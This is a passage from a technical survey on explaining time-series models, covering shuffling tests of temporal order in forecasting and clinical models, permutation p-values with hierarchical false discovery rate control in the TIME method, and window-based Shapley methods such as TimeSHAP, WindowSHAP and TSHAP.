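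Block shuffling rearranges short runs of values but keeps each run intact. If a free shuffle raises the error and a block shuffle doesn't, the model probably depends on patterns shorter than a block. *TStruct* (2026) used this method to study forecasting data rather than a model. Rearranging the blocks weakened the patterns shared by different series, but some regularities survived.

One can also shuffle only part of a sequence. Using videos of successful and failed actions, *Win-Fail Action Recognition* (2021) shuffled five of 16 frames at the start, in the middle or at the end. Accuracy fell in every case, and fell further the later the shuffled frames came. This shows where shuffling reduces accuracy most, but a model that relied mainly on a few late frames could give the same result.

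### Shuffling the input of forecasting models

Many published shuffling experiments use forecasting models, which read a stretch of past values and predict the next ones. These experiments often shuffle the entire input, so they test whether the order of the whole sequence matters.

The debate began with transformers, networks whose attention layers compare every timestep with every other. Attention alone ignores order, so designers add information about each timestep's position. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether that was enough by shuffling the input of three transformers and of a one-layer linear model that predicts with weighted sums of past values. The data were daily exchange rates and ETTh1, hourly readings from electricity transformers. The table gives the rise in squared error after shuffling, averaged over four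 forecast lengths. The paper swaps the two data sets' averages for Informer, one of the three transformers, and the table uses the correct order based on the underlying errors.

| Model | Exchange rates, shuffled | Exchange rates, halves exchanged | ETTh1, shuffled | ETTh1, halves exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 27.3% | 46.8% | 81.1% | 4.8% |
| FEDformer | −0.1% | 0.2% | 73.3% | 3.4% |
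| Autoformer | 0.1% | 1.1% | 56.9% | 0.5% |
| Informer | 2.0% | 0.2% | −0.1% | −0.2% |

Zeng and colleagues concluded that transformers preserve order poorly. The exchange-rate results support this only to a degree, because the transformers had little accuracy to lose. For forecasts of 96 days, repeating the latest rate gave an error of 0.081. The linear model's error was 0.080, while FEDformer's was 0.161, Autoformer's 0.152 and Informer's 0.952. Knowing which value is the latest seems to matter most in these data, and that depends more on position than on trend. This would also explain why swapping the halves of the input hurt the linear model more than a full shuffle did, since swapping always puts old values in the most recent positions.

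On ETTh1, two of the three transformers depended heavily on order, so the conclusion doesn't hold for transformers in general. Swapping the two halves of the input had little effect on this dataset, probably because the data follow a daily cycle. The models in the paper normally take 96 or 336 hours as input, and half of either is a whole number of days, so each value keeps its time of day after the swap.

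In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on Time-LLM, OneFitsAll and CALF, three forecasters built around language models. They compared each with versions in which they had removed the language model or replaced it with a small attention or transformer layer. If the language model contributed a special ability to handle sequences, shuffling should hurt the full version more than the others.

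On ETTh1, a full shuffle raised the error of the three forecasters with their language models intact by 51.8%, 62.1% and 50.5%. With the language models removed, the increases were 56.0%, 58.6% and 56.2%. Tan and colleagues took this as evidence that the language models had no special capacity for representing order. The results on weekly influenza data were less consistent. Time-LLM's error rose by 99.0% with the language model and 76.5% without it, while CALF's rose by 113.0% with it and 118.0% without it.

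Despite these figures, the forecasts did depend on order, since shuffling the input raised the error by at least half in Tan and colleagues' results. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review, describes it as striking that shuffling "barely changes predictions" in this line of work, which doesn't fit those results. Tan and colleagues' introduction may have caused some confusion by mentioning "no appreciable change in performance". Shuffling barely changed the gap between forecasters with and without a language model. On ETTh1, shuffling only the older half of the input raised the error by 3.3% to 12.1%, which suggests that the forecasts were mostly sensitive to order in the recent half.

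Larger experiments have since challenged the broader conclusion about language models. In *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained models on many data sets together, with a total of 8 billion observations. In one of their two designs, pretrained weights gave better forecasts than random ones on all 17 test data sets. This is evidence that language models can improve forecasts, but a forecasting model can use the order of values with or without a language model.

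In *From Images to Signals*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) turned time series into images, gave them to large vision models and repeated the tests of Tan and colleagues. On all eight data sets, a full shuffle hurt the vision model more than it hurt a version without its main network. On the influenza data, for example, it hurt performance by 162.8% with the main network and 116.4% without it. Zhao and colleagues concluded that vision models are very likely making effective use of temporal patterns, but sensitivity to shuffling can also be a sign of fragility.

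However, hiding half of the timesteps, which leaves the rest in order, also hurt the vision model more than the simpler version on all four classification data sets. In a gesture-recognition task, the vision model's accuracy fell by 29.0%, while the simpler version's rose by 1.0%. Some of the vision model's sensitivity to shuffling may come from a general sensitivity to damaged input. Percentage drops are also hard to compare between tasks. The vision model's smallest drop from a full shuffle, 29.2% in a two-class face-detection task, took its accuracy from about 67% to about 48%, no better than guessing.

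### Shuffling before training

The order test changes the input to a trained model. Some experiments instead shuffle the values within the training sequences, which measures how useful order is for learning the task. If this has little effect, the original model may still use order, just as a model may use a feature even when retraining without it has little effect.

An experiment on brain scans shows how much the design of such a test matters. *Decoding Naturalistic Speech from fMRI with Temporal Modeling and Multimodal Alignment* (2026) trained two networks to match seven consecutive scans with the speech a person was hearing. The networks were scored on how often they ranked the right speech segment in the top ten of about 2,000. One version of the experiment reordered the scans the same way in every example, and the other reordered them differently in each. Both networks were trained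 and tested on the reordered scans.

| Network | Same rearrangement for all | Different rearrangement for each |
|---|---|---|
| Context MLP, which joins all seven scans into one input | +0.33 points | −10.90 points |
| NOEMA, which applies filters to neighboring scans | −4.26 points | −18.46 points |

The Context MLP can learn that the fifth slot, for example, always holds the earliest scan, so a fixed rearrangement doesn't hurt its performance. It needs each slot to have a consistent meaning, but neighboring slots don't have to hold neighboring scans. NOEMA benefits from both properties. An ordinary shuffle, which reorders each example differently, removes both, so it can't show which one a network relies on.

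The meaning of a shuffling test also depends on whether timestamps move with the values. *MambaTG* (2026), which predicts future links in a network from past interactions, includes versions with histories shuffled in training, in use, or both. In the training version, each interaction keeps its timestamp. A model that reads the timestamps could in principle work out the original order, so this version tests dependence on position in the input rather than on time itself. The hourly hospital data have no timestamp column, so position is their only record of time.

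If a model is trained on shuffled data but run on ordered data, its error may also rise because the two don't match. *Physics-informed time-series forecasting of perovskite photoluminescence stability* (2026) used this design for a model of how solar-cell materials degrade, and the error rose. Order was useful to learn from in that case, but the rise in error can't show how a model trained on ordered data makes its predictions.

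Order helps much more on some kinds of data than on others. In *How to model Human Actions distribution with Event Sequence Data*, Surkov, Osin and colleagues (2025) shuffled events during training, among 1, 4 or 16 neighbors or across the full sequence. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among. A full shuffle multiplied perplexity by 1.02 and 1.08 on two sets of bank transactions, by 5.09 on the letters of Shakespeare's works, and by 13.00 on shopping behavior from Taobao, an online marketplace.

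### Order in medical predictions

Medical data fall between these extremes. *Large language models surpass domain-specific architectures for antepartum electronic fetal monitoring analysis* (2025) shuffled recordings from pregnancies and measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Shuffling lowered the AUC of a convolutional network from 0.824 to 0.675, but lowered that of an 8-billion-parameter language model that read the signals as text only from 0.849 to 0.813. Guessing gives 0.5, so the convolutional network lost 46% of its advantage over chance and the language model lost about 10%. Models with similar accuracy on the same recordings can therefore differ greatly in how much they depend on order.

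The effect of shuffling can depend on the error measure. *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026) shuffled the order of events 50 times in a test set of about 63,000 to test a model that predicts hospital admissions among older patients with several long-term conditions. AUC, precision and the accuracy of the predicted probabilities all got worse. But recall, the share of actual admissions that the model caught, went up, so anyone who looked only at recall would have concluded that the correct order made the model worse.

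When predicting deaths in intensive care, the order of values may add only a little to the values themselves. In *EBES* (Osin, Udovichenko and colleagues, 2024), a recurrent network reached an AUC of 0.901 on MIMIC-III, while a simple network that received only an aggregate of each patient's events reached 0.881. On a synthetic pendulum task that depends on change over time, the same two kinds of network scored 68.3% and 18.6%. The windows that TIME flagged in the hospital model could reflect real but small effects of order. Reporting each order score as a share of the window's swap score would show their relative size.

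## Deciding which windows and orderings are statistically significant

An importance score can be above zero by chance. If a model responds slightly to a feature unrelated to survival, some swaps will raise the error and others will lower it, and the average will rarely be exactly zero. TIME therefore tests the significance of each feature, then of its window, then of the order of values in that window.

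### The permutation p-value

Sood and Craven compare the model's error on the original records with its error on many rearranged copies. The p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{\#\{\pi\in P:\ \bar{\mathcal L}_\pi\le\bar{\mathcal L}\}+1}{|P|+1},$$

where $\bar{\mathcal L}$ is the average error on the original records, $\bar{\mathcal L}_\pi$ is the average error after rearrangement $\pi$, and $|P|$ is the number of rearrangements. If 2 of 50 swaps of heart rate give an error no higher than the original, the p-value is 3/51, or 0.059. If none do, it is 1/51, or 0.020. Adding 1 to both counts treats the original records as one more arrangement, so the p-value is never zero.

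Under the null hypothesis, the feature has no effect on the model's error, averaged over patients, so the original error should look like any of the errors from the swapped records. Strictly, this holds only if the feature is unrelated to the outcome and to the other features, because otherwise the random pairings are less plausible than the real one. When features are correlated, a small p-value may partly reflect the model's poor performance on impossible records.

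If the model ignores a feature, every swap leaves the error unchanged and so counts as "no higher", which makes the p-value 1. False findings therefore come from features that the model uses without benefit. Sood and Craven suggest reversing the inequality to test for features that make the model worse, as a way to detect overfitting.

The order test uses the same formula, with shuffled timesteps in place of swapped patients. In Sood and Craven's version, each shuffle applies the same rearrangement to all patients, which limits the test for very short windows. Two timesteps have only two orders, so about half of the random shuffles change nothing and the p-value is close to 0.5 however much the model depends on order. With three timesteps, one shuffle in six leaves the order unchanged, so the p-value is about 0.18 at best in a typical run of 50 shuffles. With four, it can fall to about 0.06.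 A negative result for a window of two or three hours is therefore almost no evidence that the model ignores order.

### Correcting for many tests

With 76 features and a cutoff of 0.1 for each, about seven or eight useless features could pass by chance. TIME instead limits the false discovery rate, which Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) defined as the expected share of findings that are false, counting the share as zero when there are no findings.

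Their procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and gives the $i$-th a limit of $iq/m$, where $q$ is the chosen rate. It finds the largest $i$ whose p-value is within its limit and accepts that result and all those before it. Suppose there are ten features, $q=0.1$, and the sorted p-values start 0.020, 0.020, 0.039 and 0.118. The first four limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The first p-value exceeds its limit, but the second (1/51, just under 0.02) doesn't, so both features are accepted. The third and fourth p-values exceed their limits, and so do the rest, because they are at least 0.118 and the largest limit is 0.1.

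TIME arranges its tests in a tree and uses a method that Daniel Yekutieli published in 2008. Tests with the same parent form a family. The method applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure within each family, but only if the parent test was significant. The feature tests form the first family. If a feature is significant, TIME tests its window, and if the window is significant, TIME tests the order of the values within it.

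Suppose that for heart rate in the intensive care model, none of the 200 swaps gives an error as low as the original. The p-value is then 1/201, or 0.005. TIME accepted 31 of the 76 features, so the limit was $31\times0.1/76=0.041$, and heart rate passes. The search then returns hours 30 to 40. The window test has no siblings, so its limit is 0.1, and it passes if at most 19 of 200 swaps give an error no higher than the original. Suppose none do. If 30 of 200 shuffles then give an error no higher than the original, the order test has a p-value of 31/201, or 0.154, and fails. We would conclude that heart rate and its window are important, but that there is no good evidence that order matters.

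The correction can remove many findings. In the herpes study by Lee and colleagues, which used the same method on a tree of genome regions, 242 of 1,093 blocks and groups had uncorrected p-values below 0.05 for one eye disease. If no region mattered, chance alone would produce about 55. After the correction, 107 remained.

### What the 10% applies to

The chosen rate applies within each family, not to the whole tree. Sankaran (2025), in *Package ‘structSSI’*, the manual for a program that carries out Yekutieli's procedure, warns that the rate for the whole tree is typically about three times as high. The program estimates it after the fact as

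$$q\times\frac{\text{discoveries}+\text{families tested}}{\text{discoveries}+1}.$$

If all 31 windows in the intensive care model passed, TIME tested 63 families: one of features, 31 of windows and 31 of orders. The estimate is then 19.8% if none of the order tests passed and 16.6% if they all did. *Incorporating Phylogenetic Information in Microbiome Differential Abundance Studies* gives a guaranteed limit for the tests at the bottom of the tree, equal to 1.44 times the same expression. This limit would be 24% to 29%, well above the 10% that a reader of the results might assume.

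Even these figures depend on assumptions about how the tests are related. Lynch and Guo (2016), in *On Procedures Controlling the FDR for Testing Hierarchically Ordered Hypotheses*, note that Yekutieli's guarantee is proven only for independent tests. In a doctoral dissertation that includes the work on TIME, Sood assumes that sibling tests are independent and calls the assumption reasonable. It is hard to defend for the hospital data, where several columns describe one coma score and every test uses the same patients. False discovery rates on TIME's synthetic data stayed below 10%, but Sood generated each feature separately, so those experiments didn't cover correlated features.

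Lynch and Guo proved that some of their alternative procedures work under positive dependence, which roughly means that small p-values tend to occur together. Their most powerful procedure also requires tests at different levels of the tree to be independent, which rules it out for TIME, since a window test largely repeats the test of its feature. *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (2018) presents another alternative, Focused BH, which limits false findings among the most specific results in a tree when the tests are positively dependent. This method seems better suited to an analysis whose main results are windows and orders.

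### Why fewer tests need fewer permutations

Testing features and windows instead of single timesteps reduces the number of tests in the largest family. This matters because the number of permutations sets the smallest possible p-value. If $k$ of $m$ tests reach the minimum of $1/(|P|+1)$, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure accepts them only if

$$k\ \ge\ \frac{m}{q\,(|P|+1)}.$$

The table gives the smallest such $k$ at a false discovery rate of 10%.

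| Tests in the family | 50 permutations | 200 permutations | 1,999 permutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 features | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 timesteps (10 features × 20) | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| 30 features | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,500 timesteps (30 features × 50) | 295 | 75 | 8 |
| 76 features | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| 3,648 timesteps (76 features × 48) | 716 | 182 | 19 |

With 200 timesteps and 50 permutations, a single timestep can't be significant by itself, no matter how strongly the model relies on it. For any timestep to be significant, at least 40 must have the smallest possible p-value, 1/51, or a larger number must have p-values near it, such as 79 at 2/51 or less.

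This may explain why PERM-f, a baseline in Sood and Craven's comparison, found on average only 33% of the relevant features in synthetic data with 10 features and 20 timesteps. PERM-f swaps single timesteps and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to all of them at once. Ranking features by the same kind of single-timestep score, without a significance test, found 84%, although that version had the advantage of being given the number of features to report.

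Whether the smallest p-value caused the failure depends on how many permutations PERM-f used. The supplement to Sood and Craven's preprint describes the baseline but gives no separate number of permutations for it. Sood's dissertation lists TIME's numbers, 50 and 200, for "our experiments", and anamod's *API* defaults to 50. PERM-f probably used the same numbers, but this is an inference.

The results support this explanation. The share of relevant features that PERM-f found had a standard deviation of 0.451 across models. For a quantity between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.326, the largest possible standard deviation is about 0.47, so PERM-f must have found nearly everything in some models and nearly nothing in others. A requirement for 40 simultaneous results would have this effect. The five relevant features had 100 timesteps in total, and their windows covered only some of them, so only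 some models would have had enough important timesteps. On the larger synthetic data, PERM-f found nothing in any of 100 models. It would have needed 295 results at the minimum there, and the ten relevant features had at most 500 timesteps, including those outside their windows.

The explanation is less convincing for the hospital data, where PERM-f also found nothing. With 200 permutations, PERM-f needed 182 of the 3,648 timesteps to reach the minimum p-value. TIME's 31 windows would contain that many if they averaged only six hours. The bigger problem with this data may be that swapping one hour has little effect when the neighboring hours hold the same value. This could have contributed to the synthetic results too.

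Running PERM-f again with 1,999 permutations would help separate the two causes. If it then did well on the smaller synthetic data, the original result was mostly due to too few permutations, not a weakness of single timesteps. Stopping early on timesteps that are clearly unimportant could keep the extra computation below fortyfold. Another option is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Lee and colleagues used before TIME. It compares each patient's error before and after the change, so its smallest p-value depends on the number of patients rather than the number of permutations. Sood replaced it because its assumptions may not hold for some models.

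TIME also needs enough permutations. Sood reports that using more than 20 changes the results only slightly, but this can't be true in every case. With 20 permutations and 30 features, at least 15 features would have to reach the lowest possible p-value for any to count as significant, and the larger synthetic models had only ten relevant features.

### Choosing and testing a window on the same patients

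Sood and Craven used the same validation patients to find each window and to test it. This makes the window's p-value too low, because the search tends to pick windows that happen to score well on those patients. For example, if one tests ten independent windows that have no effect and keeps the best, its p-value has a $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%, chance of being below 0.1.

TIME's search is less extreme, since it considers overlapping stretches of a feature that has already passed a test. But if the feature passed by luck, the search cuts away the stretches that contributed little and keeps the one that produced the lucky result, so the window will very probably pass too. The window test therefore adds little evidence that the feature matters. The order test is less affected because the search doesn't use shuffled records, although both depend on the same patients and the same original error.

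For an important feature, the larger problem is locating the window. The null hypothesis for hours 30 to 40 is that swapping those hours has no effect on the error. Rejecting it means that something in those hours matters, but not that all eleven hours matter or that hours 29 and 41 don't. In the earlier example of a model that averages timesteps 5 to 7 out of 8, 25 of the 36 possible windows contain at least one of the important timesteps. With enough data, all 25 would be significant, though only the window from 5 to 7 has the right edges.

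### The same problem in brain recordings

Neuroscientists have had a similar debate about electrical and magnetic recordings of the brain, which contain thousands of measurements over time and across sensors. *Nonparametric statistical testing of EEG- and MEG-data* (Maris and Oostenveld, 2007) describes a test that became standard for comparing two experimental conditions. The test computes a statistic for every sensor and moment, keeps the values above a threshold, joins neighboring ones into clusters, and scores each cluster by the sum of its values. It then shuffles the condition labels many times, finds the clusters again each time, and records the largest score. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles whose largest score is at least as high as the largest score in the original data.

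Each shuffle repeats the search for clusters, so the test accounts for how the cluster was selected using the data. TIME doesn't repeat its window search in this way. It could run the whole search on data in which the feature has already been swapped between patients, but doing this for 200 such data sets would take about 200 times as much computation as a single search.

Repeating the search still doesn't establish where a window begins and ends. The cluster test's null hypothesis is that the two conditions don't differ anywhere, so a significant result supports a difference somewhere in the recording. Researchers nonetheless often reported a cluster's first moment as the time when an effect began. Sassenhagen and Draschkow (2019) objected to this in *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data do not establish significance of effect latency or location*. A cluster's extent depends on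 the threshold and on noise as well as on the effect. The edges of TIME's windows depend on $\gamma$ and on the sample of patients in much the same way, so the objection applies to them too.

### Getting valid p-values after a search

The simplest remedy is to find the window on one half of the patients and test it on the other. Because the second half wasn't used to choose the window, an ordinary permutation test on it is valid for both the selected window and its order. However, splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for each step. The validation set has 3,221 stays, of which roughly 13% ended in death, so each half would contain only about 213 deaths.

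The holdout randomization test, which *Generalized Permutation Framework for Testing Model Variable Significance* (2021) describes, uses a different split. It fits the model on one part of the data and tests its features on another, as TIME already does. A valid window test also requires splitting the patients used for the explanation.

Selective inference uses all the data for both selection and testing instead of dividing it, but calculates the p-value only among possible data sets that would have led to the same choice. *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2016) worked this out for a method that selects variables in a linear regression. When the noise is normally distributed, the choice of variables corresponds to a set of linear inequalities, and the test statistic follows a normal distribution with parts cut off.

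Later work extended the idea to neural networks, many of which are linear within separate regions of their input. *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi, 2023) tests image regions that an explanation method has highlighted. *Selective Inference for Changepoint detection by Recurrent Neural Network* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2023) tests changes that a recurrent network detects in a time series. Both check whether the data in the selected region contain a real signal. TIME has to test whether the model benefits from the region, so one can't simply apply these methods to its windows.

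A version for TIME looks feasible, though. Each step of the search checks whether a stretch's score is below a fixed share of the feature's total score, which is a linear inequality between two averages over patients. With thousands of patients, such averages are approximately normal, so the dozen or so steps of a search would define the same kind of truncated normal distribution as in the regression case. The method would still require an estimate of how strongly the scores vary together. The resulting p-value would be valid for the window but not for its edges.

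### Measuring uncertainty about the edges

Interval-wise testing more directly addresses when an effect occurs. Pini and Vantini (2017), in *Interval-wise testing for functional data*, test every interval and give each point in time the largest p-value of any interval that contains it. A point is therefore significant only if all of those intervals are. This limits the chance of wrongly finding any point significant within any one interval that has no effect.

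Applied to the hospital model, the method would have to test every possible window, which TIME's search avoids. It would also have the same weakness as testing single timesteps. One of the intervals containing hour 35 is hour 35 alone, so the hour's final p-value can't be smaller than the p-value from swapping only that hour. For a rarely measured variable, it may be that no single hour is significant, even if the model relies heavily on the whole window.

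A check that takes less computation is to repeat TIME's search on many random halves of the patients and report how often each hour falls inside the window. If hours 34 to 40 appear in nearly every repetition and hours 30 to 33 in only half of them, the end of the window is much more certain than the start. These percentages measure stability and are not confidence levels. If the search always makes the window too short, repeating it won't reveal the error. Claiming that the earlier hours don't matter requires an upper limit on their score that is small compared with the feature's total. A non-significant test of those hours isn't enough, because it can also result from having too few patients.

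## Scoring windows for a single prediction with Shapley values

TIME averages errors over thousands of patients, so it can't show a doctor why the model predicted a high risk for one patient. Most window methods for single predictions use the Shapley value, which is a part's contribution to the output, averaged over all possible orders of adding the parts. These scores describe the model's output, so a doctor can get them while the patient is still in intensive care, before anyone knows the outcome.

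### Windows as players

Game theorists use the word "players" for the parts that share the credit. If each of the 48 hours of a patient's heart rate is a player, there are $2^{48}$ possible groups of hours, or about 281 trillion. If the players are six windows of eight hours, there are only 64. The Shapley formula stays the same, but each window is now either present as a whole or replaced by baseline values.

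Including other measurements increases the number of players again. Six windows for each of the 76 columns in the hospital data make 456 players, far too many for an exact calculation. Letting each window cover every column brings the number back to six, but the scores no longer show which measurement mattered.

The alternative is to estimate the scores with KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. It runs the model on a sample of groups and fits a weighted linear regression that predicts the output from which players are present. Each player's coefficient estimates its Shapley value. For a given number of model runs, the estimates are usually less noisy with fewer players.

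To save time, readings have to be grouped before the Shapley values are calculated. *ShaTS* (2025) describes tests on an anomaly detector for industrial equipment with 44 sensors and actuators. Calculating one score per device took nearly the same time however many timesteps the detector read. Calculating a score for every reading and then adding up the scores for each device soon took more than a second, the limit for real-time use, as the number of timesteps grew.

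### Merging old events

Bento and colleagues designed TimeSHAP for long histories. The bank accounts in their fraud study had a median of 138.5 events, such as logins and payments, and the longest history had 2,187. TimeSHAP merges old, unimportant events into a single player and keeps each recent event separate.

To find the cutoff, it splits the history into an older and a newer part and calculates the exact Shapley value of each. This takes four model runs: with both parts, with each part alone, and with neither. The newer part starts with only the latest event, and the split moves back one event at a time. The search stops once the older part's Shapley value, ignoring its sign, is below a chosen tolerance.

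The table shows the effect on 1,000 histories that the model flagged as fraud. Bento and colleagues allowed 32,000 groups per explanation, enough for an exact result with about 15 players. The last column gives the standard deviation of the scores over ten runs, divided by their mean.

| Tolerance | Median number of players | Histories short enough for an exact result | Relative spread between runs |
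|---|---|---|---|
| No merging | 138.5 | 10.0% | 1.71 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 36.5% | 1.09 |
| 0.025 | 14 | 58.3% | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 78.8% | 0.68 |

Merging makes the scores steadier. But at 0.025, the tolerance Bento and colleagues chose, the spread was still about as large as the average score, so small differences between events could easily be noise.

One flagged account had 286 events and a fraud score of 0.84. TimeSHAP merged the oldest 277. Of the remaining nine, the event with the highest Shapley value, 0.48, was a change in the account's settings four events before the latest one. A login and two payments followed, with values of 0.049, 0.089 and 0.24. The latest payment, which the model was scoring, had a value of only 0.001, so the earlier events were apparently enough to produce the high fraud score. Fraud analysts recognize this sequence as a typical account takeover.

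The scores for whole features also showed that the model relied heavily on the customer's age, and a later audit found more false alarms for older customers.

*TILTomorrow today* applies the same merging to a model that predicts changes in the intensity of treatment for patients with brain injuries. Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, in *WindowSHAP* (2023), object that TimeSHAP assumes the earliest timesteps matter least. The objection is only partly fair, because TimeSHAP checks the score of the old events before merging them. If the readings at admission raised a patient's risk, that score would normally stay above the tolerance and TimeSHAP would merge nothing, which would make the explanation slow to compute but not wrong. However, TimeSHAP can't merge an unimportant stretch in the middle of a record.

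### Three ways to divide a patient's record

WindowSHAP can merge timesteps anywhere in the sequence, and it comes in three versions. Stationary WindowSHAP divides every variable into windows of equal length. One data set that Nayebi and colleagues used has 62 variables over 120 hours. Scoring every hour separately means 7,440 players, for which KernelSHAP needed about 90 GB of memory. Ten-hour windows reduce the number of players to 744 and cut processor time by 80%.

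The boundary between fixed windows can split an event in two. Sliding WindowSHAP therefore moves a window along the record in overlapping steps. At each position, it treats the part of each variable inside the window as one player and the part outside as another. It divides each window's score equally among the window's timesteps, then averages each timestep's shares across all the windows that contain it.

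Dynamic WindowSHAP starts with the whole sequence as one window and halves any window whose score exceeds a threshold $\delta$. It then recalculates all the scores and repeats until no window exceeds the threshold or it reaches a maximum number of windows. Suppose heart rate adds 0.12 to a patient's risk, the contributions of different hours add up, and $\delta$ is 0.05. The method then halves the first window, and the scores of the two halves sum to 0.12.

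| Round | Windows and scores | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hours 1–48: 0.12 | Halve it |
| 2 | Hours 1–24: 0.02; hours 25–48: 0.10 | Halve the second |
| 3 | Hours 1–24: 0.02; hours 25–36: 0.03; hours 37–48: 0.07 | Halve the last |
| 4 | Hours 1–24: 0.02; hours 25–36: 0.03; hours 37–42: 0.03; hours 43–48: 0.04 | Stop |

The final windows all have small scores, and the important period stands out because its windows are short. A long period of raised heart rate that matters as a whole can end up split across several windows.

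The threshold also affects patients differently. If heart rate adds only 0.04 to another patient's risk, the method stops at once and gives no information about timing. Nayebi and colleagues acknowledge that a single $\delta$ doesn't suit every patient. As written, their algorithm compares $\delta$ with the score itself, not its absolute value, so it would never divide a window that strongly lowers the risk, which seems unintended.

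The WindowSHAP paper compares its method with KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP on three recurrent networks, using 50 random test samples for each. One test replaces each value at the highest-scoring timesteps with the sequence's maximum minus that value. The other replaces whole stretches starting at high-scoring timesteps with the sequence's mean. The better explanation is the one whose chosen timesteps, when changed, raise the model's error more.

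| Data | Sequence | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain injury records | 120 hours, 62 variables | Condition after six months | WindowSHAP and TimeSHAP about equal, both ahead of KernelSHAP |
| Brain injury monitoring | 360 steps of 10 seconds, 8 variables | Dangerous pressure in the skull | WindowSHAP ahead, with over twice the rise in error |
| MIMIC-III | 48 hours, 26 variables | Death within the next 48 hours | KernelSHAP slightly ahead when whole stretches were replaced |

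WindowSHAP won most clearly on the monitoring data, but those 50 samples came from only 25 patients, so they were not all independent. Nayebi and colleagues also tuned the settings of WindowSHAP and TimeSHAP, while KernelSHAP had none to tune. On MIMIC-III, the dataset most relevant to the running example, scores for single hours did slightly better than scores for whole stretches. This happened even though the test replaced whole stretches, which should favor a method that scores them. For predicting deaths in intensive care, these tests support windows mainly as a way to save time.

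### An exact score for one window

All versions of WindowSHAP estimate their scores with KernelSHAP. Le Nguyen and Ifrim, in *TSHAP* (2025), avoid sampling by using only two players, one window and everything outside it. The score of window $w$ is then

$$\phi(w)=\tfrac12\Big[\big(f(x)-f(x_{\text{without }w})\big)+\big(f(x_{\text{only }w})-f(\bar x)\big)\Big],$$

where $x$ is the full input and $\bar x$ is the baseline input. The first difference is what the window adds when it comes second, and the second difference is what it adds when it comes first.

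Suppose a model outputs 0.9 for a patient's full record, 0.4 with the window removed, 0.7 with only the window present, and 0.5 for the baseline. Adding the window raises the output by 0.5 if the rest of the record is already present and by 0.2 if it is not, so the window's score is the average, 0.35. Adding the rest of the record raises the output by 0.2 if the window is already present and lowers it by 0.1 if it is not, for a score of 0.05. The two scores add up to 0.4, the difference between the outputs for the full record and the baseline.

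The outputs for the full record and the baseline are the same for every window, so the model computes them once and then runs twice more for each window. A sequence of 200 timesteps with windows of 20 that start every five timesteps has 37 windows, which require 76 runs with one baseline. TSHAP interpolates the scores of windows at intermediate positions. "Exact" refers to the two-player calculation, since TSHAP doesn't compute the Shapley values of single timesteps.

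Like Sliding WindowSHAP, TSHAP scores each timestep by averaging the scores of the windows that contain it. This spreads credit to irrelevant neighbors. Suppose a model uses only timestep 50, and a window 20 timesteps long starts at every timestep. Every window that contains timestep 50 gets the full credit, and together these windows cover timesteps 31 to 69. The averaged scores form a triangle that peaks at timestep 50, so 38 irrelevant timesteps also appear relevant.

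TSHAP's region-of-interest step is meant to fix this. It keeps the windows whose absolute score is more than 10% of the largest, and joins consecutive ones into a region. It then applies the two-player formula to the region, divides the resulting score equally among the region's timesteps, and gives all other timesteps zero.

The published algorithm doesn't specify how to combine the windows in a group into a region. If the region included every timestep the windows cover, it would still run from 31 to 69 in the example, and the problem would remain. The results imply a narrower region. One natural choice is the stretch from the end of the first relevant window to the start of the last, which in this case is only timestep 50.

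Le Nguyen and Ifrim tested both versions on a hand-written model, so they could work out what the scores should be. The model counts the cycles in two stretches of sine wave within an otherwise silent signal and checks whether the two frequencies add up to more than 60. In the table, precision is the share of reported timesteps that are relevant and have the right sign, and recall is the share of relevant timesteps the method finds. Times are for 30 test signals.

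| Method | Precision | Recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSHAP, averaged windows | 0.486 | 0.975 | 6 seconds |
| TSHAP, regions of interest | 0.952 | 0.780 | 6 seconds |
| Sliding WindowSHAP | 0.542 | 0.975 | 9 seconds |
| Stationary WindowSHAP | 0.614 | 0.946 | 534 seconds |
| Removing one of ten segments at a time | 0.611 | 0.950 | 0.4 seconds |

The region step nearly doubled precision but missed about a fifth of the relevant timesteps. Removing one segment at a time, with no Shapley calculation, did about as well as Stationary WindowSHAP in less than a thousandth of the time. But this model mostly adds up separate contributions from two stretches. In models where the effect of one window depends heavily on another, removing one segment at a time can give misleading scores.

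The region step was less reliable on five real data sets from the UCR archive, a public collection of time series. Le Nguyen and Ifrim set the 10% of timesteps with the most positive scores to zero, separately did the same for the most negative scores, and measured the difference between the two resulting probabilities, where larger is better. TSHAP's averaged windows had the highest mean difference, 0.213, compared with 0.194 for Sliding WindowSHAP and 0.183 for the regions. On Chinatown, whose series have only 24 timesteps, the regions scored 0.008.

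### How the division changes the score

Two window methods can give the same window different scores even if both calculate Shapley values exactly. Suppose a model multiplies three inputs, each equal to 1 with a baseline of 0, so the output is 1 only if all three are present. If each input is a separate player, each gets a score of 1/3, and the first two total 2/3. If the first two are grouped into one window, that window and the third input are the only players, and each gets 1/2. Grouping the first two inputs therefore lowers their combined score by 1/6 and raises the third input's score by the same amount.

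The third input's score rose because of how the *other* inputs were grouped. In a model that needs all of ten windows, a window scores 1/10 if the other nine are separate players and 1/2 if they form one player. Stationary WindowSHAP would give the window 1/10, and TSHAP would give it 1/2. These scores are the same if any one of the ten windows is enough to produce the output.

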